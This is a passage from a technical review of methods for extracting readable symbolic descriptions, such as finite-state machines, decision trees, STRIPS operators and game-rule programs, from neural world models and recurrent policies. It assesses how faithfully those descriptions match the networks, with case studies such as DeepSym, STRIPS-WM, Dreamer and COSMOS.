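In the easy condition, the untrained network gives nearly the same table as the trained one. A network with random weights still carries information about recent symbols, and in this condition a symbol nearly identifies the state. Only the medium condition shows a benefit from training. The study is small, with five training runs per condition, and the clustering was given the correct number of states. But the untrained-network control takes little compute and would be worth running on any graph built from recorded codes.

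X also tested whether the current cluster is enough to predict the next one. In the easy condition, knowing the current cluster lowered the average prediction loss from 1.371 to 1.266, and adding the previous cluster lowered it only to 1.256. A much larger second drop would have meant that the graph was leaving out history needed for prediction. The same test would work on code graphs, and it doesn't require knowing the true states.

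The clusters did affect the trained networks' output. In the easy condition, X replaced an internal vector with one from another sequence. The output changed by a KL divergence of 0.009 if the two vectors belonged to the same cluster and 0.236 if they didn't. This is evidence that the clusters summarize what the network predicts. It isn't evidence for the transitions between clusters, because X measured the output only at the edited position and apparently made the edit after the last layer, where it could not affect later positions.

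### Game-playing policies as finite-state machines

An earlier method changes the network so that its computation does pass through its discrete states. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) applied it to recurrent policies for Atari games. These networks choose actions without predicting the game, so the extracted machines describe only how an agent plays. The extraction would work in much the same way on a recurrent world model.

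1. Train a recurrent policy and record its memory vectors and the features it computes from each image.
2. Train two autoencoders, called quantised bottleneck networks, to reproduce the memory vectors and the image features. Each unit in the middle of these autoencoders can only take the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert them into the policy, so that both the memory and the image features have to pass through the discrete units.
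4. If the policy gets worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it and record each discrete memory state, the discrete observation that followed, the next memory state and the action.

After step 3, the next memory state depends only on the current one and the observation. The modified network therefore always repeats a recorded transition from the same state and observation, so no threshold is needed. Whether the machine also describes the original network depends on how well the autoencoders work.

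Koul and colleagues first tried this on problems whose correct finite-state machine was already known. In nearly every case, they recovered it exactly after merging redundant states with a standard algorithm. The exceptions show that small errors can make the extracted machine much larger. For one set of binary strings, a modified network with 96% accuracy produced 115 states when four would have been enough.

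In *Pong*, minimisation reduced one version of the policy from 380 memory states and 374 observations to 4 states and 12 observations. It reduced three other versions to 3 states, one per action. All four versions kept the maximum score of 21. In the machine that Koul and colleagues examined, each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the policy plays without using memory.

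Results were worse on *Breakout*, where the original policy scored 773 and the best modified one 423. After clearing the first set of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue, and the modified network never did. This moment is so rare that the autoencoders had not learned to reproduce it. The threshold removed the cellar for a similar reason.

### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, objected that minimal machines are hard to understand because they merge states with different meanings. Minimisation preserves the machine's choice of actions but ignores what is happening in the game. The paper shows four different moments in *Pong* that all lead to the same state of the minimal machine.

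Gaps in the records cause a further problem. A table with 380 states and 374 observations has 142,120 cells, and a game that plays out the same way every time fills very few of them. The minimisation method that Koul and colleagues cite was designed for incomplete tables. It can merge two states if their recorded entries don't conflict, and can fill in the blanks freely.

Suppose a policy goes through four states in a loop and sees a different image in each:

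| State | Action | Image seen next | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | 1 | B |
| B | down | 2 | C |
| C | up | 3 | D |
| D | down | 4 | A |

Only 4 of the 16 combinations of state and image ever occur. Merging A with C and B with D gives a machine with two states, "up" and "down", whose missing transitions can be filled in more than one way that matches the records perfectly. If images 1 and 3 always lead to "down" and images 2 and 4 to "up", the policy seems to react to the screen and have no memory. If the machine instead switches state at every step, whatever the image, the policy seems to count steps and ignore the screen.

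Something like this seems to have happened in *Pong*. One of the machines that Danesh and colleagues extracted had 383 states before minimisation, and its next state never depended on the image, so it was a fixed sequence of moves. After minimisation it had three states, and in all three the next state depended on the image. It is therefore unclear whether the policy ignores the screen or relies on it. We cannot tell from records of a game that never varies, but we could test it by moving the ball and watching the policy's response.

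Scores on less predictable tasks also suggest that the filled-in blanks matter. In *Lunar Lander*, where the starting conditions vary, minimisation reduced one policy's score from 205 to 147. If the minimal machine had been equivalent to the larger one in every situation that arose, the scores should have differed only by chance.

Danesh and colleagues propose keeping the full machine and simplifying the drawing. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the policy goes round only once, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. None of this changes the machine's behaviour, and the simplified drawing keeps the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation.

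Another *Pong* machine, with 384 states, had very few of these. The team's worked example has a single decision point, at the start of each round, where the policy chooses between three sequences of moves. The images that led to different choices were almost identical, but the ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate sequence for each.

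Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices matter by removing one branch at a time and replaying the game. They left a branch out if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games, which they ran without randomness, they could remove every decision point this way, leaving a fixed list of moves that scored just as well. The pruned machine no longer describes the policy faithfully, because the policy does choose between branches. Danesh and colleagues say that pruning tests whether a choice is useful and is not meant to preserve behaviour.

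Their method has trouble with games with randomness. Different episodes then produce largely separate sets of states, and the machine becomes too big to analyse. They suggest that either the extraction needs improving or the policies really store many separate move sequences.

### Filling in the blanks

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to imitate a recurrent policy. The second network's memory is a single categorical latent, trained with Gumbel-Softmax. The user sets the number of possible memory states directly, whereas in Koul's design it grows exponentially with the number of discrete units. Hudák and colleagues then run the network on every combination of memory state and observation and record the output probabilities, so the resulting machine is complete, with no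 empty cells.

The extracted machine describes the second network exactly, but that network may differ from the original policy. On seven planning problems, machines with just three memory states performed nearly as well as the policies they imitated. On the largest problem, with 520,000 environment states, the value fell from 0.61 to 0.58. The gap was wider for some policies that had to handle many versions of an environment at once. In one of these cases, the same imitating network without the discrete memory matched the original, so the loss came from restricting the memory and not from poor training. These figures compare performance and don't measure how faithfully the machines reproduce the original policies.

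*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) collects data by querying the network instead of using recordings. The method builds a table with a row for each input sequence it has tried and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the network's output for that combination, and sequences with identical rows become one state. A transition that rarely occurs in normal use still takes only one query. According to a short survey in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), researchers have used extracted automata to verify formal properties of recurrent networks and to study how transformers operate. For a world model that updates its own codes, the inputs could be actions and the outputs codes, but the number of queries would be a problem for a model with as many possible code grids as IRIS.

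## Decision trees, planning operators and programs fitted to what a model has learned

A graph of recorded transitions has an arrow for every distinct step, so it soon becomes too large to read. An alternative is to find a few short rules that account for all the steps. A trained network first turns the recorded images into symbols. A separate learner, such as a decision-tree algorithm or a constraint solver, then searches for rules that fit the resulting table of symbols, actions and outcomes. Unlike compiling operators from Latplan's weights, this works with any network that produces discrete codes.

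The outcomes in the table can come from the network's encodings of the real next images or from its own predictions. Rules fitted to the real images would include the bounce even for the network that wrongly predicts that the ball sticks at the right-hand wall, and the quality of the fit would not reveal this error. Such rules are written in the network's codes, but its transition model has influenced them only by shaping those codes during training.

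### A sphere on a cup

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a simulated robot arm that pokes and stacks spheres, cubes, cups and two kinds of cylinder. An encoder turns a depth image of an object into a few bits. A decoder takes the bits and the action, and predicts how far the object will move and the force at the robot's wrist. The network does not reconstruct the image, so the bits need to record only what affects the outcome. The team increased the number of bits until adding more no longer reduced the error, and stopped at two.

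The two-bit codes are unusually easy to label. Averaged over ten training runs, 99.9% of spheres shared one code and 100% of cups shared another. Horizontal cylinders received a third code 93% of the time. Cubes and upright cylinders shared the fourth code because they respond to a poke in the same way. When the team trained a two-bit autoencoder to reconstruct the depth images, all five kinds of object most often received the same code. Training on effects clearly helped here, although a cropped image of a single object is also much simpler than an Atari frame.

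One case shows how the system gets from an image to a rule:

1. The robot pokes spheres of ten sizes from the front, the side and above. Because they all roll, the encoder gives them the same code, 10. Cups get 11. (The assignment of codes varies between training runs.)
2. The robot releases a sphere over a cup. A second encoder examines both objects and adds a bit for how they relate. When the lower object is a cup, this bit is roughly 1 if the cup is larger than the object above it. In this case the sphere is too big to fit, so the bit is 0.
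3. A second decoder predicts from the five bits how the two objects will move. Five bits have 32 combinations, so the decoder can make only 32 different predictions. Each one defines an effect category.
4. A decision tree learns to predict the effect category from the bits. The branch for 10, 11 and 0 ends in a leaf where the sphere comes to rest on the cup with a probability of 0.959.
5. A program converts each branch into an operator in a probabilistic version of PDDL. The bits along the branch become its requirements, and the leaf's probabilities become its possible effects.

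The relation bit is harder to name than the others because calling it "larger than" would be wrong for some pairs. It also switches on when the upper object is a small cup, apparently because a small cup barely moves whatever it lands on.

The team also wrote part of the final rules by hand. The learned rules could not be chained to build a tower, because a learned effect such as "category 2" is not a requirement of any other rule. The team added facts for which object is on top of the tower and which objects are still available, and counters for the tower's height and the number of objects in it. In an earlier draft, Ahmetoglu and colleagues print an operator in full, and four of its seven requirements are hand-written facts of this kind.

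The finished tree has 24 leaves and an accuracy of 94.8%. On 20 random tower-building problems, the planner found a workable plan for 95%, and the robot completed the tower in 70%. When the team trained the same network with continuous values and clustered them afterwards, planning success fell to 25% and tower completion to 15%, mainly because the clusters often misclassified cups. In both cases the team used the model with the most accurate tree out of ten.

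The rules' probabilities were too high for some goals. To build a tower of height one from four objects, the robot has to nest them inside each other. The planner estimated an average success rate of 68% for this. Of 25 attempts, 8 had a faulty plan, 9 had a correct plan that failed in execution and 8 succeeded, so correct plans worked 47% of the time. For towers of height three, correct plans worked in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with an estimated 93%.

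### Whose behaviour did the tree learn?

The probabilities in the tree's leaves suggest that its 94.8% is not a fidelity score, although Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe the tree as reproducing the decoder. The branch for the sphere and the cup fixes all five bits, and stacking is the only action, so the decoder can make only one prediction there. A tree fitted to the decoder's output would give that prediction a probability of 1, but this tree gives it 0.959.

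The earlier draft supports this reading. Its tree had 32 branches, enough for every combination of the five bits, and its encoder involved no random sampling, so the tree could have copied the decoder perfectly. Yet its average accuracy was 75%. The labels were most likely the effects the robot observed, each assigned to the nearest of the decoder's categories. If so, 94.8% measures accuracy against these observed effects, and the remaining 5.2% reflects differences between objects that the bits do not encode.

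The team's second experiment, on an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, does use the network's predictions. The encoder $f$ turns the image $x_t$ into 13 bits $z_t$, and the decoder $g$ predicts how each pixel will change under the action $a_t$. Adding this change to the image and encoding the result gives the predicted next code:

$$\bar z_{t+1} = f\big(x_t + g(z_t, a_t)\big).$$

The tree learns to predict $\bar z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$. In the formula, however, the next code also depends on the current image $x_t$ through a continuous path that bypasses the bits. The bits describe only the empty square and, in some cases, the tiles next to it. When the empty square moves, it gets new neighbours that are visible in the image but missing from the old code. No rule based only on the current code and action could therefore always predict the network's next code.

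The planner moved the empty square to the right place in 88% to 93% of problems, depending on the distance, compared with 10% to 24% for random moves. It ignored the other tiles, so it did not solve the puzzle. Ahmetoglu and colleagues do not report how often the tree correctly predicted the network's next code, which would have been the tree's fidelity score.

### Solving for bits and operators together

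DeepSym's tree has to use the bits that the network provides. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, June 2026) uses the network's codes to build a graph, then discards them and chooses new bits that make the rules short.

The network learns from pairs of images taken before and after a numbered action, such as moving a mug to a particular place on a table. The encoder turns each image into a code of up to seven numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. A predictor learns to give the next code from the current code and the action. Another network learns to identify the action from the two codes, which discourages the encoder from giving every image the same code. After training, every code that occurs in the recordings becomes a node in a graph, and every recorded step becomes an arrow.

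As in the maps of Dedieu and colleagues, the graph's arrows join the codes of real images, not predicted ones, but the graph, unlike those maps, has no threshold for rare transitions.

A constraint solver then gives each node $s$ a string of $m$ bits, $x_s$, and gives each action $a$ four lists: the bits that must be true ($\mathrm{pre}^+_a$), the bits that must be false ($\mathrm{pre}^-_a$), the bits it makes true ($\mathrm{add}_a$) and the bits it makes false ($\mathrm{del}_a$). For every recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$, the action must be possible at $s$ and must produce the bits of $s'$:

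$$\mathrm{pre}^+_a \le x_s, \qquad \mathrm{pre}^-_a \le 1 - x_s, \qquad x_{s'} = \mathrm{add}_a \lor (x_s \land \lnot\,\mathrm{del}_a).$$

These constraints allow a useless solution in which every node has the same bits and no action requires or changes anything. Such operators still reproduce every recorded step. To rule this out, the solver also treats an action as impossible at any node where it was never recorded, so at least one of the action's requirements must fail there. In the simulated table-setting task, the graph has 101 nodes and 70 actions, giving 7,070 node-action pairs. The recordings contain 206 of these pairs, and the solver treats the other 6,864 as impossible.

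When Ajith and Chamzas removed this assumption, the solver used only two different bit strings (a separate constraint stopped it from using just one), matched every recorded step and allowed all 6,864 missing combinations. Planning success fell to zero, so a perfect fit to the recorded steps was no evidence that the rules were good.

### Transitions the operators cannot explain

The solver can violate some constraints. An operator may get bits of a recorded next state wrong, with a penalty of one point per bit, but the action must still be possible in the starting state. The solver can also leave an action possible in states where the recordings never show it. It minimises the wrong bits first, then these exceptions, then the number of effects and finally the number of requirements.

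| Task | True states | Graph nodes | Different bit strings | Bits | Wrong bits | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Table setting, simulated | 101 | 101 | 101 | 35 | 0 | 9 |
| Table setting, real photographs | 71 | 111 | 71 | 35 | 0 | 13 |

The operators explained every recorded step in all three tasks. With real photographs, the solver did this partly by merging nodes. If the same action leads from one node to two different nodes, a deterministic operator can explain both steps only if those two nodes have the same bits. Merging reduced 111 nodes to 71 states, the true number. This probably makes the rules more accurate, but it may make them less faithful, because the predictor still receives 111 different codes and could make different predictions for two codes that the solver merged.

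A wrong bit could mean that the network has confused two states, the recording contains an error, or the environment is not deterministic. The solver's score treats these cases alike. If the unexplained step is a real but rare event, such as a dropped cup, the operators will leave it out.

The assumption about missing actions also makes gaps in the recordings look like facts about the world. In one simulated problem, the shortest route through the learned graph takes 20 actions. Four would be enough on a real table, but that route passes through an arrangement missing from the recordings.

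### Better plans than the network's own

Ajith and Chamzas gave each method a start image and a goal image, then checked its plan on a hand-built graph of the true states. They tested 200 problems at each distance between start and goal. STRIPS-WM solved every problem in the blocks task and in the table-setting task with real photographs. In the simulated table-setting task, its success rate fell for distant goals, even though its operators had reproduced every recorded step.

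They compared it with four other methods. The first tried action sequences in the trained predictor and chose the one whose final predicted code was closest to the goal. The second searched systematically through the predictor's codes. The third grouped continuous latent states into a road map, and the fourth was a version of Latplan that received the action labels. All four generally got worse quickly as goals became more distant, although the road map solved the blocks task. Searching the recorded graph directly was a stronger alternative, with 93.5% success on the real photographs, compared with 100% for the operators.

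Ajith and Chamzas also applied their solver to the graph that Latplan had learned for the blocks task, which had only 13 states for the task's 16. This raised the number of solved problems from 67 to 113 out of 600. The solver therefore helps even with a poor graph, but it cannot separate states that the network has merged.

The systematic search used the same trained network as STRIPS-WM, so its failure suggests that the operators don't fully match the network's predictions. If they did, the two searches should have found similar plans. They probably differ because the network predicts a next code for every action, including picking up a banana that isn't there. The operators rule out such actions, but this restriction comes from the absence of those actions in the recordings. Some of the search's failures may instead occur because several codes can represent the same arrangement, and the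 search has to reach one particular goal code.

The operators' success is therefore evidence that they describe the task well, and weak evidence that they don't describe the network. In the finished system, a separate classifier reads the new bits from the start and goal images, and the planner uses only the operators, so the predictor isn't used.

### Short rules with awkward symbols

The operators for the blocks task are short enough to check by hand. The task has three identical blocks, three stacks and a gripper that can hold one block. The 18 operators average 4.5 requirements and effects each, far fewer than Latplan's operators for the 8-puzzle. If positions 1 to 3 are the bottom row, 4 to 6 the middle row and 7 to 9 the top row, the operators lead to exactly 16 bit strings from the state with one block in each stack, and they permit every legal move and no illegal ones.

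Six of the nine bits have obvious meanings. Three show which stacks have at least two blocks, and three show which stack has all three blocks. The remaining bits, b0, b1 and b2, jointly represent the bottom row and the gripper, and no single bit means "the gripper is holding a block" or "the second stack is empty". For example, when the second stack and the gripper are both empty, b0 is true if the first stack has two blocks and the third has one, but false if it is the other way round.

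This may be because the solver is set up to favor short rules. A person would probably use ten facts, one for each position and one for the gripper, and each of the 18 actions would change two of them, giving 36 effects. The solver found rules with nine bits and 30 effects. These shorter rules use variables that are less natural, as happened when the ball was recoded by counting cells from the wall behind it.

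The 35-bit operators are much harder to read. The operator for picking up the banana from position 7 requires three bits to be true and changes ten, whereas a hand-written operator would change only the banana's position and the state of the gripper. The solver had five minutes per run and may not have found the shortest version.

### Programs from a game video

In *Finite Automata Extraction*, Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar (2025) train a network that learns a dictionary of up to 16 small images, or sprites. The network redraws each frame of a game by using a softmax to choose a sprite for every cell of an 8 by 8 grid. The sprites serve as symbols, and they are easy to ground because a person can look at the dictionary and recognise Pac-Man or a ghost. Grouping duplicate sprites then turns each frame into a grid of named objects.

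A search program then writes rules for one kind of sprite at a time, in a small language made for the purpose. Each rule has one condition, such as "next to Pac-Man", and one action, such as "change into empty space". The program starts with no rules and works through the frames in small batches. It tries every way of adding or removing one rule and keeps the change that most improves its prediction of the next grid. When no change helps, it moves on to the next batch. From a single video of a simplified *Pac-Man*, it learned these rules:

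| Sprite | Correct rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Red ghost | Follow Pac-Man; turn blue when Pac-Man reaches a power pellet | The same, but also change into Pac-Man when next to a blue ghost |
| Blue ghost | Change into a pair of eyes when next to Pac-Man | Disappear when next to Pac-Man |
| Power pellet | Disappear when next to Pac-Man | The same |
| Eyes | Return to the centre | Disappear |

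The extra rule for the red ghost reflects the network's mistakes in identifying sprites. Red and blue ghosts never appear together in this game, but the network sometimes detected sprites that were not in the frame. The small pellets have no rules because the network failed to learn a sprite for them.

Results for the shooting game *River Raid* were worse. The learned program correctly moves the player's shots up, but it also makes them vanish at three arbitrary positions. It has no rules for the black boat, which appeared too rarely. The language cannot express random events, so no program written in it could describe how new boats appear.

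Goel and colleagues compared the programs with an older rule-learning system and with GameGAN, a neural simulator they trained on the same video. On new *Pac-Man* footage, the programs had a next-frame error of 7.06 and GameGAN had one of 40.64. The older system had an error of 6.91 by predicting that nothing would change. This measure evidently can't distinguish useful rules from a prediction that nothing moves, so the comparison with the correct rules is more informative.

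Checking these programs against a neural simulator would not measure their fidelity. The network that finds the sprites only redraws frames, so it makes no predictions for the programs to match. GameGAN does predict the next frame, but the programs did not come from it.

### Comparing the targets

| Rules | Fitted to | Scored against | Agreement with the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSym, robot | Probably observed effects, sorted into the decoder's categories | Effect categories; tower building in simulation | Probably not measured |
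| DeepSym, 8-puzzle | The network's predicted next codes | Final position of the empty square | Not measured |
| STRIPS-WM | Codes of recorded images | Recorded steps; plans on a hand-built graph | Not measured |
| Finite Automata Extraction | Sprite grids from a game video | Game video; hand-written correct rules | Not possible, as the network makes no predictions |

The missing measurement would take very little work for two of these systems. DeepSym's stacking decoder has only 32 possible inputs, so someone could list all its predictions and compare them with the tree's most likely effects. For STRIPS-WM, the full comparison in the simulated table-setting task would take 7,070 predictions and would show what the predictor does with the 6,864 combinations missing from the recordings, where the operators depend most on the solver's assumption.

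Finite Automata Extraction could describe a neural simulator if it were given video that the simulator generated. If it were run on rollouts from the *Pong* models that Lu and colleagues studied, it might produce a rule for a ball that reverses in mid-flight. That rule would be wrong about *Pong* but useful for finding out what the model had learned.

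## Models in which codes share the work with continuous vectors

In DeepSym's 8-puzzle, the predicted next code depended partly on the current image, so no rule over the codes alone could always match it. Many world models are designed to predict from both discrete codes and vectors of real numbers, so a person could know what every code means and still be unable to say what the network will predict.

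### A ball with a hidden speed

Suppose the ball on four cells can roll at different speeds. On each tick it takes as many steps as its speed, rounded to the nearest whole number, and bounces at the ends as before. Friction then halves the speed. A network has learned this world perfectly. It has a code for the cell and a code for the direction, and it stores the speed as a real number outside the codes. From (1, R), it makes these predictions:

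| Stored speed | Steps | Codes after one tick |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 3, R |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2, R |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1, R |

Both codes have obvious meanings, yet the same pair of codes has three different successors. If the speeds at (1, R) are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, the network predicts no steps 20% of the time, one step 40% of the time and two steps 40% of the time. A rule that reads only the codes must pick one of these, so its fidelity in this state can't exceed 40%. For all codes $c$ and actions $a$ together, the ceiling is

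$$F^* = \sum_{c,a} w(c,a)\,\max_{c'} P(c' \mid c,a),$$

where $P(c' \mid c,a)$ is the share of moments with codes $c$ and action $a$ at which the network predicts $c'$. A rule with probabilities could state the three shares correctly, but it would make a deterministic network look random.

Earlier codes recover some of the missing information. A ball that has just taken two steps had a speed between 1.5 and 2.5, so its speed is now between 0.75 and 1.25 and it will take one step next. If it has just taken one step, its speed is now between 0.25 and 0.75, and it may stop or continue.

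This network uses its codes, but they omit something a rule needs. The earlier network, which kept the ball's heading in both a code and a vector, had codes that contained everything a rule needed, but it read only the vector. A continuous path can cause either problem, and each requires a different test.

### Dreamer's two-part state

The main example is the Dreamer family, in which a continuous recurrent state $h$ runs beside the sampled state $z$. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented this design in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* as part of PlaNet, an agent that plans by simulating the results of its actions. They argued that sampling the state afresh at every step makes it hard to carry information over several steps. In theory, training could set the noise to zero for part of the state, but it may not find that solution. They therefore added $h$, which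 is not sampled, and reported that good planning required both parts. PlaNet's $z$ was also continuous, but DreamerV2 later made it categorical and kept $h$.

In DreamerV2, the current codes $z_t$ affect the next codes only through $h_{t+1}$, which the network computes from $h_t$, $z_t$ and the action. A rule that predicts the next codes from only the current codes and the action therefore leaves out $h_t$. The networks that predict the image, the reward and the end of the episode also take both $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input, so even knowing all the codes would not determine the predicted image.

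However, $h$ has no private view of the environment. As Hafner and colleagues required for PlaNet, all information from the images has to pass through the sampling of $z$. Unrolling the update of $h$ over three steps gives

$$h_3 = f\big(f(f(h_0, z_0, a_0), z_1, a_1), z_2, a_2\big),$$

so with a fixed starting value, $h$ is fully determined by past codes and actions. Rules over the whole history could in principle omit nothing. The same was true of the discrete-bottleneck transformer that Dedieu and colleagues mapped. In practice the number of histories is hopeless, since two steps of DreamerV2's codes already allow about $10^{96}$ combinations.

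The recurrent state $h$ also makes the codes harder to name. The encoder takes $h$ as input along with the image, so the same image can receive different codes after different histories. According to Hafner and colleagues, the loss term that pulls the codes towards the model's prediction also encourages DreamerV2 to reuse information from past steps when it reconstructs images. If $h$ already places the ball in cell 3, the decoder can draw it there without information from $z$, and a code might stand for "the ball bounced early" instead of a position. Someone looking for a code that means "cell 3" would then not find one, even though $h$ contains the ball's position.

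A controlled experiment in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) suggests that a model stores information in $h$ when it can. Vakalis trained a model in the style of DreamerV3 on synthetic images that combined a few slowly changing variables with a much more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe could predict the variables from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. Vakalis then added an output trained to predict the variables. When this output had access to both $h$ and $z$, the model encoded the variables in $h$, and $z$ continued to encode the distractor.

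When the output could read only $z$, the codes came to encode the variables. As Vakalis gave the task more weight in training, the $R^2$ for reading the variables from $z$ rose from 0.547 to 0.877. In a version with two variables, shuffling the correct answers among the training examples lowered the $R^2$ to −0.040, so the task itself caused the change. Cutting off an output's access to $h$ can therefore put the relevant information where rules over codes can refer to it. It does not make the transition rule readable, because $f$ still uses $h$.

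*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the latest Dreamer model. It compresses video frames into continuous representations, and its dynamics model predicts those, so there are no discrete codes to read.

### Looking for Crafter's materials

If $h$ carries much of the state, one can look for symbols in $h$ itself. Saldyt and Zand tried this in *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, an undated four-page preprint. They used their own copy of DreamerV3 on Crafter, the survival game in which Eaton and colleagues had studied IRIS. They took a list of true symbols from the game, such as whether grass, wood or rock was in the scene, and computed the correlation between each symbol and each entry of $h$. The model was not given these symbols in training.

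The materials did show up in $h$, but each was spread over many entries. Saldyt and Zand then trained a version with a sparsity penalty, an extra loss term that grows with the size of a vector's entries and so pushes the model to use few of them. They report that this forced the model to encode materials in a single variable, though the agent's reward fell slightly.

These results are only suggestive. Saldyt and Zand call their aim qualitative, and they plot correlations and rewards without reporting numerical values. It is also unclear which vector became sparse, because their method penalises a newly added code and leaves $h$ unchanged, but the plot shows $h$. As with Liu's symbols for V-JEPA 2, an untrained copy of the model would have been a useful control.

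They hope eventually to plan with the symbols, and propose a function that predicts the next symbols from the current ones, the action and $z$. Even if each symbol matched one material, rules over the symbols alone could therefore be incomplete in the same way as rules over the ball's cell and direction.

### Symbols that choose a module

COSMOS, from Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models*, gives symbols a definite job in the prediction and leaves the rest to vectors. Its environment is a flat scene in which an agent pushes coloured shapes north, south, east or west, and heavier shapes can push lighter ones. One prediction works as follows:

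1. A pretrained segmentation model cuts the image into objects, and an encoder turns each object $i$ into a continuous vector $S_i$.
2. CLIP, a frozen model trained to match pictures with text, compares each object with a list of colours and shapes. A straight-through Gumbel-softmax picks one value for each attribute, such as "red" and "circle". Another component supplies the object's position.
3. The network combines these symbols with the actions and compares them with a learned label for each of several modules. The comparison selects a module $r$, an object $p$ to update and a second object $c$ that may affect it.
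4. The chosen module, a small neural network, computes the change: $S_p \leftarrow S_p + \mathrm{MLP}_r(S_p, S_c, R_r)$, where $R_r$ is the module's label.
5. After several such updates, a decoder draws the next image from the vectors.

The symbols in COSMOS are grounded from the start, because people chose the list of attributes and CLIP assigns them. These symbols describe the selection in step 3, so a faithful rule might be "when the agent pushes a red circle north, module 2 updates it". They don't describe how module 2 then updates the circle, which depends on continuous vectors. The selection isn't purely symbolic either in the faster version that Sehgal and colleagues used in practice, because the network chooses the second object using a vector computed from $S_p$. Two objects with the same symbols could therefore lead to different choices.

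The slides for a talk, *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Object-Oriented Compositional World Models*, use the example of a cyan circle that CLIP labels as blue to explain why a model would keep both symbols and vectors. If the prediction used only symbols, the decoder would draw the circle in the wrong colour, while a model that used only vectors would tend to overfit to the combinations of attributes in its training data.

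They tested this on scenes with combinations of objects that never occurred in training. In one test, the objects behaved normally. In the "team" test, pushing an object also moved others of the same colour. The "sticky" test did the same, but the objects that moved together also started next to each other. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted next image, in thousandths, averaged over three training runs. In the version without symbols, the continuous vectors also choose the module.

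| Test | COSMOS | Without symbols | Graph network | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, 3 objects | 0.77 | 3.51 | 9.89 | 12.1 |
| Team, 3 objects | 4.60 | 12.4 | 8.92 | 13.9 |
| Sticky, 3 objects | 4.23 | 11.4 | 7.94 | 13.6 |
| New combinations, 5 objects | 0.41 | 2.45 | 12.0 | – |
| Team, 5 objects | 5.53 | 9.64 | 7.01 | – |
| Sticky, 5 objects | 4.15 | 6.07 | 6.21 | – |

COSMOS had the lowest error throughout, though its five-object "sticky" result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 3.21). It also deviated least from the goal in a simple planning task. The version with only symbols did worst, and the slides and the paper give somewhat different explanations for this. According to the slides, such a model generalises trivially to new combinations but fails because symbols are too coarse. The paper suggests that its modules overfit to the combinations seen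 in training.

It is also unclear how much the symbols improved the prediction of movement. Sehgal and colleagues measured how well each model reconstructs the current image, which requires no prediction. In the three-object "sticky" test, the reconstruction error was 0.49 for COSMOS and 7.72 for the version without symbols. This difference of 7.2 is as large as the difference in next-image error, and the other two three-object tests show nearly the same pattern. The two kinds of error are not necessarily additive, but the symbols most likely served mainly to keep the autoencoder from deteriorating during training, as it did in the version without them. With five objects, the gap in prediction error was clearly larger than the gap in reconstruction error, so better modelling of movement may have contributed there.

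### Symbols for the reward only

Neurosymbolic World Models, which Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) introduced in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, use symbols for a different part of the computation. The dynamics are those of DreamerV3, with the same $h$ and $z$. A small network reads both and gives probabilities for a few symbolic properties $s$, such as the agent's coordinates. A function written by a person then computes the reward from those properties:

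$$p(r \mid z, h) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid z, h).$$

If the goal is one square of a grid, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to its column and 0.8 to its row, the predicted chance of a reward is 0.72. The model predicts the end of an episode in the same way. Because the reward function is explicit, a user can replace it with one for a new goal without retraining the world model.

Tamassia and colleagues tried this in five environments: a small and a large grid of four rooms (MiniGrid), a small and a large three-dimensional version with a first-person view (MiniWorld), and *Sokoban*. In the room environments, the training goal was in the top right room and the test goal in the bottom left one. In *Sokoban*, they moved the boxes' targets. A search program then planned inside the learned model, expanding its search tree 256 times per move. The table gives its success rates when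 the model had received the true symbols throughout training. Each figure comes from nine episodes. Harder problems start further from the goal.

| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniGrid, large | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| MiniWorld, small | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| MiniWorld, large | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| *Sokoban* | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The average was 75.6%, but it fell to 69.6% when the model received the true symbols only in certain places, such as the centre of each room. The same search with a perfect simulator reached 79.3%, so the limited search probably explains more of the failures than errors in the model do. Tamassia and colleagues also trained new policies for the test goals entirely inside the frozen models. With full symbol training, these policies adapted to all five tasks almost immediately. DreamerV3 succeeded only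 in the small grid, even though it could learn a new reward predictor from relabelled recordings.

Like Latplan's compiled effects, the reward rule is exact because the model evaluates the rule itself. But it doesn't predict where the agent will go, and the symbols lack the information for a rule that would. In the room environments, they omit which way the agent is facing, so the action "forward" from the same coordinates can lead to different places. In *Sokoban*, they include the positions of the boxes but not the player's, and whether a push moves a box depends on where the player stands.

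The symbols also have no influence on the dynamics. Changing $s$ from one room to another would change the predicted reward but not the agent's next simulated position, because $h$ and $z$ are computed without $s$. The symbols may not mean what their names suggest, either. Tamassia and colleagues point out that a model trained without true symbols can learn any mapping that predicts the training reward correctly. It might use one pair of coordinates for the goal and another for everywhere else.

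### Measuring the continuous path

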